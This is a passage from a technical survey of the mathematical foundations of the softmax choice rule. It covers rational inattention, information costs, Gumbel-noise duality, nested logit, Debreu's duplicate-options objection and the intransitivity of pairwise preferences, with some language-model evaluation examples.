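Matějka and McKay interpret the cost in terms of yes-or-no questions. If the person learns by asking such questions, and each one costs the same, then by Shannon's coding theorem the entropy-based cost is proportional to the expected number of questions the strategy requires. A yes-or-no question can supply at most log 2, or 0.693, units of information, so at λ = 0.5 each question costs 0.347.

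In the example with even odds, the best strategy uses 0.328 units, or 0.47 of a question, but someone making a single choice can't ask part of a question. Asking "is A better?" gives them a full answer and a net value of 0.653, which is lower than the theoretical 0.717.

To come closer, the person has to ask about several choices together. With seven such choices, there are 128 possible patterns of which option is better. The Hamming code, from communications engineering, consists of 16 of these patterns, selected so that every other pattern differs from one of the 16 in exactly one place. Four questions identify the closest of the 16, and a person who chooses according to that pattern gets each choice right 87.5% of the time. This takes 0.57 questions per choice, compared with a theoretical minimum of 0.46 for the same accuracy. Larger batches get closer to the minimum. As Matějka and McKay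 mention, Shannon derived the softmax formula in 1959 for a problem of this kind, when he asked how fast a channel can carry a message without distorting it too much on average.

Interpreting the cost as a number of questions justifies it only as an average over large batches of choices, and requires someone who already knows all the answers. Suppose A and B are usually worth the same, and one of them is better by 1 in only one choice out of 100, with even odds on which. This prior is also exchangeable, so the person still takes the better option 88.1% of the time when there is one, but the average cost falls to a hundredth of what it was. An informant could make this possible by answering questions such as "Is there a difference anywhere in the first fifty choices?", with each later question halving the range. A person who has to inspect the options can't answer that question without looking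 at all fifty choices, and each inspection adds to the cost.

Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the cost function they assume. Laboratory tests and rival cost functions are relevant to whether people face a similar cost.

### Prior beliefs that tilt the choice

People often have some idea in advance of which option is better, perhaps from a brand name or past experience. Suppose that in the example with λ = 0.5, the person starts out 70% confident that A is better, and that A is in fact better in 70% of such choices.

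The normalisation condition gives A a weight of 0.763. When A is better, the odds of choosing it over B are (0.763/0.237) × exp(2), or 23.7, and the person takes it 96.0% of the time. When A is worse, the odds are (0.763/0.237) × exp(−2), or 0.43, and the person still takes it 30.3% of the time.

An analyst who assumes the plain softmax rule and knows λ would multiply the log-odds by 0.5 to estimate the difference in value. This gives +1.58 when A is better and −0.42 when it is worse, while the true differences are +1 and −1. The table shows the same calculation for other priors.

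| Prior that A is better | Weight on A | Takes A when better | Takes A when worse | Inferred gap when better | Inferred gap when worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.119 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.763 | 0.960 | 0.303 | +1.58 | −0.42 |
| 80% | 0.894 | 0.984 | 0.533 | +2.07 | +0.07 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Once the prior is above 79%, the analyst concludes that A is better even when it is worse. A higher information cost has a similar effect. With a prior of 70% and λ = 1, the weight on A rises to 0.933. The person then takes A 84% of the time when it is worse, and the analyst infers that A is better by 1.63.

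In each row, the error is the same whether A is better or worse. With the 70% prior it is 0.58 in both cases, because it equals λ times the log-odds of the weights. An analyst who sees many such choices can therefore add a constant for A to the model and correctly recover the difference of 2 in A's advantage between the two cases. But, as with any uneven default, the analyst can't separate this constant from A's actual value to the person using choices alone. Comparing people who have different expectations but the same tastes would help.

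The person isn't making a mistake, given the cost of information. In the first three rows they choose the better option 88.1% of the time, whatever the prior. The information cost is 0.164 with even odds but only 0.123 with the 70% prior, because they start out less uncertain. Whichever option is recommended, they are also 88.1% sure that it is better when they choose. Maćkowiak and colleagues list this as a general feature of rational inattention, since small changes in the prior often leave the set of possible final beliefs unchanged. The prior affects how often the person arrives at each belief.

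Matějka and McKay prove that if an option improves in the prior and nothing else changes, the person takes it at least as often as before. This can fail when the person has no control over the signal. In their counterexample, two situations are equally likely. Option 1 is worth −2 in the first situation and 4 in the second, while option 2 is worth 0 and −2. The person observes the value of option 2 with an error of less than 1 in either direction. This is enough to tell the situations apart, so they take option 2 in the first and option 1 in the second. If the value of option 2 in the second situation rises from −2 to 0, it is the same in both situations, and observing it no longer tells them apart. The person then always takes option 1, which is worth 1 on average, so the improvement reduces option 2's share from half of all choices to none. A rationally inattentive person would avoid this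 by observing something else.

### Options that nobody examines

The last row of the table shows a different kind of behaviour. With a prior of 90%, the person acquires no information, always takes A, and is wrong one time in ten.

This is because, at this information cost, the person wants signals that leave them 88.1% sure of one option or the other. Greater certainty would cost more than it is worth. Beliefs after a signal have to average out to the prior, and a weighted average of 88.1% and 11.9% can equal 70% but not 90%. With a 90% prior, the person is already surer than the 88.1% they would seek. Full information would raise their average value from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1, but would cost 0.163. A less costly signal that only slightly lowered their confidence in A would be worth nothing, because they would still choose A.

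The same threshold comes from the condition for zero weight. If the person always takes A, the condition for B is

g exp(−2) + (1 − g) exp(2) ≤ 1,

where g is the prior probability that A is better. It holds once g is at least 0.881.

No finite β reproduces this behaviour, because plain softmax gives every option some chance of being chosen. An analyst can also learn very little from the behaviour, because choices that never vary are compatible with any value of B in the cases where B is better, as long as the person expected too little from B to look.

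When there are more options, people may examine some and ignore others. For example, the person who knows which door hides the option worth 1 can get a net value of 1.434 by choosing between the other two doors, so they never take the certain 1. An analyst who applied the softmax rule would infer that the option worth 1 is infinitely bad, even though the person takes the option worth 0 12% of the time. Matějka and McKay give a version with two buses and a train. If one bus is fast, the other is slow and the train is in between, the traveller spends all their attention on telling the buses apart. They may still do so when there is some chance that both buses are slow and the train is the best choice.

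A person may start choosing an option they had ignored when the choice set changes. Suppose someone removes the door that hides the option worth 2, and the person learns nothing from which door was removed. They still think the remaining unknown door is equally likely to hide 0 or 2, and they compare it with a certain 1. The weights are now one half each, and the odds of taking the option worth 1 over the option worth 0 rise from zero to 2.7. IIA fails even though the values and λ stayed the same.

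### Two weaker forms of IIA

Something close to IIA does hold as long as the prior stays fixed, and Matějka and McKay state it as two axioms. In the doors example, this means that the prizes behind the doors vary while the person's prior about them stays the same.

- The odds of door 1 over door 2 depend only on the prizes behind these two doors. They don't change when the prizes behind the other doors change.
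- If doors 1 and 2 hide the same prize, the odds between them are the same whatever that prize is, and whatever the other doors hide.

The formula implies both. The odds of choosing door i over door j are (P0(i)/P0(j)) exp((u(i) − u(j))/λ), which have no term for any third door. When the prizes are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are P0(i)/P0(j). If a person takes door 1 twice as often as door 2 when both hide a mug, they must also do so when both hide a pen.

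Matějka and McKay also prove the converse. If the person sometimes takes each of at least three doors, and the two axioms hold, then the formula gives the person's choice probabilities for some set of door weights and prize values. Luce's original axiom is stronger, because it requires the odds of a pen over a T-shirt to be the same whichever doors hide them. If that held too, the weights would have to be equal.

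The axioms let us test the formula without knowing the prior or the values, but passing the test doesn't show that a person is rationally inattentive. The axioms can hold with weights other than those that solve the normalisation condition. For example, a person with a fixed habit of favouring door 1, who incurs a penalty for departing from it, also satisfies both axioms. The two explanations give different predictions when the prior changes. In the earlier example, if the prior on A rises from 50% to 70%, a rationally inattentive person raises the weight on A from 0.5 to 0.763, while the person with the habit leaves it unchanged.

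The axioms also don't cover adding or removing doors, which generally changes the prior. As a result, the model avoids Debreu's objection about duplicates and allows a new option to make an old one more popular.

### Options that are hard to identify

In Matějka and McKay's model, the cost of learning depends only on the information in the final recommendation. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, argues that this leaves out some of the learning. Suppose a person has to choose between two health insurance plans, one with high coverage and one with low coverage, and doesn't know which is which. High coverage suits them if their health risk is high, and low coverage if it is low. All the possibilities are equally likely. An adviser who always recommends the right plan supplies log 2, or about 0.693, nats of information, whether or not the person already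 knew their health risk. The model therefore assigns the same cost to a person who has to find out about both the plans and their own health as to one who only has to find out about the plans.

Engh's model assigns costs to two tasks, filtering and sorting. The person begins with an exposure distribution φ, which describes how often they would come across each kind of option before looking for anything in particular. Filtering changes this mix into the mix they choose overall and costs ηλ per unit, where η is between 0 and 1. Sorting then matches the kinds of option to the circumstances and costs λ per unit. In the insurance example with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, perfect matching costs 0.173 if the person knows their health risk and 0.347 if they don't.

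The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to

φ(i)^η P0(i)^(1−η) exp(u(i)/λ).

Engh's model reduces to Matějka and McKay's formula at η = 0. At η = 1, exposure replaces the weights P0 as a fixed default, which gives the formula for costly deviation. The table shows the model's results for the example with λ = 0.5, a 70% prior on A, and equal exposure to A and B.

| η | Takes A when better | Takes A when worse | Inferred gap when better | Inferred gap when worse |
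|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.303 | +1.58 | −0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.169 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

If the person encounters A and B equally often, the prior distorts the inferred values less as η rises, and not at all when η = 1. If they encounter A more often, perhaps because a shop displays it more prominently, the exposure itself biases the choice.

Engh also proves that whenever η is above zero, the person never rules out an option to which they have some exposure, because excluding it completely would take infinitely sharp filtering at the margin. With a prior of 90% and η = 0.5, they still take B 11% of the time overall, and 73% of the time when B is better. Even an option that is worse in all circumstances keeps some probability, because the person can fail to recognise it.

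Engh suggests estimating η from the arrival of a new option that leaves the relative exposure of two existing options unchanged. Suppose the arrival doubles the overall odds of one existing option over the other. At η = 0, the odds between them in any given circumstances also double. At η = 1, those odds stay the same, as IIA requires. If they rise by 41%, which is half of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, η is 0.5. The method works only if the values stay the same when the new option arrives. It also requires data on how the same kind of person chooses in different circumstances, because the relationship doesn't hold for averages over people with different tastes.

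### A price that varies with the situation

The examples so far have used a single λ, but some options are easier to assess than others, and some people assess them more easily than other people do. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers a population in which each person has partial information about the values and knows their own price of information. It assumes that the prior doesn't depend on this price, which is a strong assumption because people with a low price of information have probably learned more already.

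*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) lets λ depend on observable features of the situation and estimates it from choices. The method is semiparametric, meaning it doesn't assume a particular formula for how λ varies or how tastes are distributed. In Wang's application, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, decide whether to take a job. They can see the pay and a description but have to work out how well the job would suit them.

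Wang estimates λ from how the share of workers who take a job rises with its pay. If information took no effort to get, each worker would know their own minimum acceptable pay, and the share would rise over a range as wide as the spread of those minimums. If information is hard to get, workers can't easily tell which jobs suit them. They rely more on the pay, which they can see, so more of them switch from refusing to accepting within a narrow range. Wang therefore infers a higher λ for types of description where the range is narrower. To separate this effect from that of pay itself, Wang needs λ to come arbitrarily close to zero for some descriptions. Pay also has to vary independently of how well the jobs suit the workers.

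Wang used 137 job postings from 2017, in 35 groups of similar tasks with different pay, and sorted them by whether the description specified the task and the amount of work.

| Description specifies | Estimated λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task and workload | 0.0033 | 0 to 8 |
| Workload only | 0.0079 | 0 to 2.11 |
| Neither | 0.0134 | 0 to 8 |
| Task only | 0.0164 | 0 to 0.60 |

The lowest estimate is for the clearest descriptions, as one would expect, and the highest is five times as large. If these estimates were right, β would be five times as large for some postings as for others, and an analyst who used one β for all of them would misjudge the workers' values. But every interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with free information for any of the four types. The highest estimate is also for descriptions that specify the task, although one would expect it to be for those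 that specify nothing. Wang had to assume how many workers saw each posting. An alternative model with a standard family of taste distributions gave a λ of zero throughout, but it fitted the data less well. One could use the estimator to measure λ without fixing it in advance, but 137 postings are too few to establish that λ varies.

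## Do several derivations add up to stronger support?

Four arguments with different starting points arrive at the softmax rule, and one might count this in the rule's favour. Perceptual noise, information costs and the axioms for artificial agents all lead to it, and Pitis takes this convergence as evidence of the rule's "structural importance". The opposing view is that the agreement is unsurprising, because each derivation builds in the exponential by assuming IIA, additive costs or Shannon's measure of information.

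How much support several derivations add depends largely on whether their assumptions can fail separately. Suppose each of four derivations needs an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true of people. If the assumptions are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one is true. If they are four versions of one assumption, the chance is still 20%. Pitis's survey suggests that the real case is somewhere between these two, since it identifies IIA as common to three of the six axiomatic derivations: Luce's, Yellott's, and that of Fudenberg and colleagues. For independent noise added to value, IIA is equivalent to Gumbel noise, and for an additive cost it is equivalent to an entropy cost. An experiment in which IIA fails therefore counts against all three.

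### Gumbel noise and the entropy price are two sides of one function

In a random utility model, the surplus W(u) is the average of the highest total. With Gumbel noise and β = 1, it is log Σ exp(u(j)) + 0.577. *Stochastic modelling of urban structure* uses this formula to measure consumers' welfare.

The slope of W with respect to an option's value is the probability of choosing that option. A tiny increase in the value raises the highest total by the same amount if the option is chosen, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the running example, raising the best option's value from 2 to 2.01 raises W by about 0.0067, which is 0.01 times the 66.5% probability of choosing that option.

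The convex conjugate of W is another function, this time of the choice probabilities:

C(p) = max over u of [Σ p(i) u(i) − W(u)].

Leave out the constant 0.577 and set the derivative for each u(i) to zero. This gives p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j)), so u(i) = log p(i) + log Σ exp(u(j)). Substituting this into C(p) leaves Σ p(i) log p(i), which is minus the entropy. Taking the conjugate a second time returns the original function:

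log Σ exp(u(j)) = max over p of [Σ p(i) u(i) − Σ p(i) log p(i)].

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is the problem of a person who incurs an entropy penalty with an even default. The Gumbel noise and entropy representations can each be derived from the other by algebra, so they don't count as separate confirmations of the formula. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* points out that the maximum-entropy argument also solves the same problem.

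*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shows that the entropy in a model with noise is the average random term of the winning option, up to a constant. In the running example, the winner's random term averages 2.985 when the option worth 0 wins and 0.985 when the option worth 2 wins, because a poor option usually needs a large random term to win. Subtracting the constant, 0.577, gives 2.408 and 0.408, which are the surprises, −log P(i), whose average is the entropy.

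The algebra holds even if there is no actual noise. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives the relation between slopes and choice probabilities from convex conjugacy alone, for models that may have no random utility version.

### Normal noise has a cost function as well

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove that every random utility model with smooth noise has a matching cost. The noise must have a positive density everywhere and not depend on the values, and the choice probabilities must vary smoothly with the values. The noise can be correlated across options. The match might be a point in favour of the softmax rule if only Gumbel noise had a matching cost, but the result covers many other kinds of noise.

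Their proof starts from a symmetry. If tea becomes slightly more valuable, it gains as many choices from coffee as coffee would gain from tea after the same improvement. This is because either change switches choices between them only when the two are nearly tied for first place. The choice probabilities are therefore the slopes of a single function, W. Since W is also convex, its conjugate is a cost that leads to the same choices.

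With two options and normal noise, the person picks the better option with probability p = Φ(d/s), so the marginal cost of accuracy at p must be sΦ⁻¹(p). Under the entropy cost, it is log(p/(1 − p)). Adding up the marginal costs from an even split, with s = 1.702, gives the following totals.

| Probability of the better option | Entropy cost | Cost that matches normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
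| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.634 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.679 |

The belief that careful choice takes effort gives no reason to prefer one column to the other.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also identify a condition that does select the softmax rule. Suppose choice probabilities are proportional to some increasing function w of value, as IIA suggests. The effect of option j's value on the probability of option i is then −w(u(i)) w′(u(j)), divided by the square of the sum of the weights. By the symmetry between tea and coffee, w(u(i)) w′(u(j)) must equal w(u(j)) w′(u(i)), so w′/w is the same at every value, which is true only if w is exponential. Noise and costs both imply the symmetry, but we get the exponential only by also assuming the proportional form.

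The theorem equating noise with costs covers only one choice set at a time, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that no single additive cost can reproduce normal noise in every choice set. In their example, x-type options are worth about 1.13 and y-type options are worth 0. With two x's and one y, each x has probability 0.453 and the y has 0.095. With one x and six y's, the x has probability 0.457 and each y has 0.090. Moving to the larger set therefore raises the probability of an x and lowers that of a y. An additive cost can't produce this, because changing the choice set then affects probabilities only through one multiplier, which moves the probabilities of all the shared options in the same direction.

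Conversely, some costs match no noise distribution. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove this for Harsanyi's logarithmic cost with four or more options. Fudenberg and colleagues give a related example in which an option worth −1 is chosen over one worth 3 with probability 0.191. Adding an option worth 0 lowers this probability to 0.177, and adding another option worth 0 lowers it to 0.161, which is a larger drop. Noise can't produce a larger second drop, because either new option alone would lower the probability by 0.014, and the first has already taken some of the wins that the second would take.

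### Costly information doesn't select the softmax rule either

Fosgerau and colleagues extend the duality to rational inattention. Like Matějka and McKay, they measure information as a difference between two entropies, but they replace ordinary entropy with a generalised entropy. This is minus the conjugate of the surplus for any chosen random utility model. The inattentive person then chooses as in that model, except that each option's value shifts by an amount depending on the average choice probabilities, P0. With ordinary entropy and λ = 1, the shift is log P0(i), which gives Matějka and McKay's formula.

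Suppose A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1, with even odds, and λ = 1. With ordinary entropy, the person picks the better option with probability 0.731. With the generalised entropy for normal noise, the probability is 0.722, as in the normal model. In both cases, the person finds information costly and allocates attention optimally.

The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), states the equivalence for one given prior, and *Identification of a class of index models* (2020) also describes it as holding when the prior stays constant. If the prior changes, the shifts change too. A random utility model can then still fit the person's choices only if the analyst assigns new values to the options, even though the person's tastes are the same.

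A numerical example in the 2017 version shows that an exchangeable prior doesn't guarantee equal weights unless the information cost also treats the options alike. Five options have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the prior is exchangeable. With Shannon entropy, the person chooses each option 20% of the time on average. Fosgerau and colleagues then put three options in one group and two in another, and halve the cost of telling apart options within a group. For example, a shopper who looks at one vegetable also learns something about how fresh the others are. The person now chooses each option in the larger group 22.1% of the time and each option in the smaller group 16.9%.

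The share of choices that go to the best option also rises, from 28.3% to 35.5%. Fosgerau and colleagues find this difference surprising, but we should expect some improvement when part of the information becomes easier to acquire.

None of this is evidence that people have generalised entropy costs, because one builds such a cost from the choice probabilities one wants to reproduce. Fosgerau and colleagues check that the cost is zero when choices are unrelated to the values, and that it has a limited form of convexity, but these are weak requirements. Not every cost fits their scheme, and Harsanyi's logarithm is again an exception. The result shows that "information is costly" has few implications for the choice rule until someone specifies the cost. A defender of the softmax rule therefore needs a reason to use Shannon's measure in particular, from the coding argument or from experiments.

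### How separate the assumptions are

At some step in every derivation, one quantity adds while another multiplies. In Luce's argument, with the assumption about value differences, those differences add and odds multiply. In Ortega and Braun's axioms, the costs of successive steps add and their probabilities multiply. In Shore and Johnson's axioms, the entropies of separate choices add and their probabilities multiply. Only exponentials and logarithms convert between addition and multiplication, so they appear in every derivation.

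These are still claims about different things. IIA could fail for a person whose search costs are additive, and a modeller can treat two choices as independent whatever the person's costs are. So the derivations are not all the same argument, but their agreement mostly reflects a fact about exponentials. Radioactive decay and compound interest are also both exponential, because in each a quantity is multiplied by the same factor at every step. That isn't evidence that children grow exponentially, which depends on whether their growth works the same way.

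Duality also makes further derivations easy to produce. In one model from Fudenberg and colleagues, the person imagines that an adversary, Nature, will add a bonus ε(i) to each option, chosen to leave the person as badly off as possible. Nature incurs a penalty for making bonuses small. If that penalty is exp(−ε), Nature's best bonus is −log p(i), and a person who guards against Nature follows the softmax rule with β = 1. If the penalty is −log ε, the result is Harsanyi's rule. The model isn't an independent foundation for softmax, because the exponential is already in the penalty that produces it.

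Counting the derivations that reach softmax also leaves out equally reasonable models that lead to other choice rules. One is Thompson sampling, in which an agent unsure of the values draws a possible value for each option and takes the highest. In an example from Pitis, option a is worth 2 or 5 and option b is worth 0 or 4, with each value equally likely. The agent chooses a three times in four, so the odds of a over b are 3 to 1. Adding an option worth exactly 3 reduces these odds to 2 to 1, which violates IIA. Models with normal noise or quadratic costs also lead to other rules. Researchers have looked for foundations for the softmax rule partly because it was already widely used, so we would expect more derivations of it than of its rivals.

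Pitis's claim is more persuasive for artificial agents, whose designers can make the assumptions true. For people, each derivation supports the rule only as far as there is evidence for its assumptions.

### One choice problem and the next

When β is set to match across them, all four arguments give probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 for options worth 0, 1 and 2. If the values are unknown, this agreement is trivial, because any three positive probabilities fit the softmax rule for some set of values, such as u(i) = log p(i). The rule becomes informative when the same β and values have to explain several choice problems, and in that case the four arguments give different predictions.

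| | Maximum entropy | Gumbel noise | Entropy price | Rational inattention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The modeller's estimate | How good each option seems, or what the analyst fails to record | How the person carries out the choice | What the person finds out |
| Does the chooser know the values? | Left open | Imperfectly, or fully if the noise is the analyst's | Yes | Not at first |
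| What forces the exponential | Entropy as the measure of spread, with a known average value | Gumbel noise, or IIA | Relative entropy as the cost | Mutual information as the cost |
| All values double | Depends on the new average | Log-odds double if the noise stays the same | The value part of the log-odds doubles if the price stays the same | Log-odds double under an exchangeable prior; otherwise the weights change too |
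| The person expects more of an option whose value is unchanged | No change unless the average changes | No change | No change unless habits change | The person usually takes it more often |
| A new option arrives | Depends on the new average | Odds between old options stay the same | The same, if the default odds do | Odds between old options can change |

In the row on stakes, the three options become worth 0, 2 and 4. A person with fixed Gumbel noise or a fixed weight on entropy then takes the best one 86.7% of the time, up from 66.5%, and so does a rationally inattentive person with an exchangeable prior. A modeller who assumes that the average shortfall stays at 0.425 predicts 81.7%. A person with a fixed capacity for information, who can't save it for later, stays at 66.5%.

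Prior beliefs can reverse the effect of higher stakes, so that a person chooses the better option less often. In the earlier example with a 70% prior on A and λ = 1, a rationally inattentive person takes A 97.4% of the time when it is better and 84% of the time when it is worse. If the difference in value doubles from 1 to 2, the person looks more carefully and relies less on the prior. They then take A only 30% of the time when it is worse, but their rate when it is better also falls slightly, to 96.0%. For a person with an entropy price and a fixed habit of the same initial strength, the rate when A is better would instead rise from 97.4% to 99.0%.

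*A Maximum Entropy Model of Bounded Rational Decision-Making with Prior Beliefs* says that Ortega and Braun's general model avoids independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Whether it does depends on how a new option changes the default, which the entropy penalty doesn't specify. Rational inattention does predict this change, but only if the analyst knows what the person infers from the new option being added.

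Two mechanisms that each produce the softmax rule can fail to produce it when they operate together. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* allows for people who are unsure of their payoffs and for analysts who don't observe all of what those people care about. Suppose a person has an entropy price with β = 1, and the analyst misses features of each option whose value follows a standard Gumbel distribution. To the analyst, the person's choices look as though each option had two independent Gumbel terms. The sum of two such terms isn't Gumbel, so by Yellott's theorem IIA fails. The odds of choosing the better of two options are 1.95 when the known difference in value is 1, and 3.87 when it is 2. The softmax rule would require the second figure to be the square of the first, or 3.81, so the discrepancy is small in this case.

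## Similar options, and what pairwise comparisons can test

Debreu objected to IIA in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. His example involved two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with buses. A traveller takes a train half the time and a red bus half the time. A blue bus then starts running on the same route, and the traveller doesn't care about colour. IIA keeps the odds between the train and the red bus even, and the buses are equally attractive, so all three have a probability of 1/3. The train's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the blue bus offers nothing new. It would make more sense for the train to keep its 1/2 and for each bus to get 1/4.

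In Pitis's version with text, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and the other has different content. The softmax rule gives each answer 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the distinct answer gets 9%.

As with the identical cups of coffee, the Gumbel derivation goes wrong because it gives each bus its own independent random term, but most of what makes a traveller favour the bus on a particular morning applies to both buses.

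### Grouping similar options

The standard repair is the nested logit model, which McFadden set out in 1978. The modeller first sorts the options into groups called nests, for example one for buses and one for trains. Within nest k, the person follows the softmax rule with a rationality coefficient β_k. The nest as a whole has the log-sum-exp value

V_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k u(j)),

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. The person picks nest k with probability proportional to exp(μV_k), where μ sets how sharply the choice between nests follows their values. If μ equals every β_k, this is the ordinary softmax rule. If μ is smaller than β_k, an extra option in a nest takes probability mainly from the others in that nest. The table shows the effect when all the options are equally good.

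| μ/β_k | Train, against two buses | Distinct answer, against ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax rule) | 0.333 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

IIA still holds among the options within a nest. The model works well if similar options form clear groups, but someone has to choose the groups, and many options don't fit clearly into one. A tram, for example, resembles a bus in some ways and a train in others.

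### Duplicates under rational inattention

Rational inattention avoids Debreu's objection without nests. Matějka and McKay call two options duplicates if the person is certain beforehand that they are worth the same, even without knowing how much. The best weights P0 maximise the average of λ log Σ P0(j) exp(u(j)/λ). Duplicates have the same value of exp(u(j)/λ) in every situation, so this average depends only on their combined weight. Adding a duplicate therefore leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged. The model doesn't determine how duplicates divide their share, so the two buses could have probabilities of 1/4 each, or 1/2 and 0.

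Options that are similar but not identical share probability to a lesser degree. In Matějka and McKay's example, each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. The train is always worth 1/2, so all three options have the same average value. The correlation between the two buses' speeds can vary. The table gives the buses' combined share at λ = 0.5 and, for comparison, their share if the traveller knew both speeds.

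| Correlation between the buses | Share of the buses, λ = 0.5 | Share of the buses, speeds known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0.878 | 0.750 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0.813 |

The more alike the buses are, the less often at least one is fast, and the less often the traveller takes a bus. In the first row the buses are duplicates, and the traveller takes the train with Debreu's probability of 1/2. In the last row the traveller never takes the train, although it would be the best choice 19% of the time.

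This answer to Debreu works only if the person knows which options are duplicates. If an evaluator doesn't know which of Pitis's 11 answers are paraphrases, the prior is exchangeable, the model reduces to the plain softmax rule, and the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability again. A quick glance might reveal the paraphrases, but the model then has to treat what the glance reveals as part of the prior.

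### When a new option helps an old one

Under rational inattention, adding a new option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay show this with three options and two possible situations. Suppose the first situation has a probability of 0.75 and λ is 0.5.

| | First situation | Second situation | Share without option 3 | Share with option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
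| Option 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 3 | 1 | −1 | – | 0.725 |

With only the first two options, finding out which situation holds isn't worthwhile, so the person always takes option 2. Adding option 3 makes that information more valuable, because option 3 is the best choice in one situation and the worst in the other. The person now investigates, and takes option 1 on learning that the second situation is likely.

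No random utility model can produce this if the values and the noise stay the same. A person takes option 1 from all three only when its total is the highest, and in that case it would also have beaten option 2 alone. So adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing another, a property called regularity. Correlated noise and nests can fix how the model handles duplicates, but they can't make it violate regularity.

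People violate IIA. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto added a decoy to a choice between two products. The decoy was clearly worse than the first product but not clearly worse than the second, and adding it raised the first product's share. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found violations of IIA in an AI system and lists this attraction effect as one of three context effects in people. The other two are the similarity effect, in which a new option takes its share mainly from options like it, and the compromise effect, in which an option gains from being in the middle.

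Rational inattention doesn't easily explain the attraction effect. In Matějka and McKay's model, the person never chooses an option that is worse than another in every situation, so adding the decoy changes nothing unless it alters beliefs about the other two options.

Amos Tversky published earlier evidence of the similarity effect in 1972. In his experiments, people chose among gambles, among college applicants, and among patterns of dots, where they had to pick the pattern with the most dots. IIA failed for the gambles and the applicants in the direction that similarity would suggest, but held up well for the dots. This suggests that IIA fails when options differ in several respects that people have to weigh against each other, as essays do. In a 2006 review of decades of such findings, Jörg Rieskamp, Jerome Busemeyer and Barbara Mellers treat the violations as systematic and related,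 and often as quite reasonable responses to the environment.

### What is left to test with pairs

Evaluators usually see two outputs at a time, so there is no third option to act as a decoy or a duplicate. IIA places no constraint on a single pair. But the softmax rule still predicts a relationship across pairs, called the product rule, in which the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

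Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Under softmax we multiply them, so the odds of A over C should be 9 to 1, or 90%. With normal noise, we add distances on the normal curve instead. A probability of 75% corresponds to 0.674 standard deviations, and twice that distance gives A a 91.1% chance of beating C.

Telling these apart takes a lot of data. Even if the two figures of 75% are known exactly, it takes about 2,700 comparisons of A with C for the gap of 1.1 percentage points to be twice the standard error. If those figures must be estimated too, it takes about 5,000 comparisons of each pair.

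The two kinds of noise differ more when choices are very lopsided, but if an evaluator clicked the wrong button once in 200 comparisons, those errors would hide the difference.

Pairwise comparisons are much better for detecting similarity. Suppose an evaluator is evenly split between two essays on different subjects. Someone then corrects a typing error in the first essay, and the evaluator prefers the corrected version to the original 95% of the time. The product rule implies that the corrected essay should also beat the second essay 95% of the time. Correcting one typing error shouldn't make that much difference, and 52% seems more likely.

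Correlated noise explains the pattern. If the noise is normally distributed with correlation ρ between two options, the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms is proportional to √(1 − ρ). Two versions of one essay share nearly all their noise, so a tiny difference in value decides the comparison. If the noise is independent between different essays, the figures of 95% and 52% imply a correlation of about 0.999 between the noise in the two versions.

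Experiments with people have found the same pattern. In 1969, Tversky and Edward Russo asked people which of two shapes was larger, and the answers were more one-sided when the shapes were alike. In 1971, David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked 234 people which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three film stars. A model that gave each celebrity a single value fitted the answers poorly, and one in which people ignore what two options have in common fitted better.

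### Preferences that go round in a circle

The product rule can also fail more drastically, if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A also beats C at least half the time.

Tversky looked for such circles in 1969 with five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. People tended to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, because the difference in chances was hard to see. They tended to choose the better chance when they compared the two gambles at the ends, where the difference was obvious, and this completed a circle. But Tversky had picked the eight participants from a group of 18 because a preliminary session suggested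 they might behave this way, so the experiment shows that circles can occur but not that they are common. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues have since argued that a person whose preferences are transitive on each trial but change between trials can produce reversals like these.

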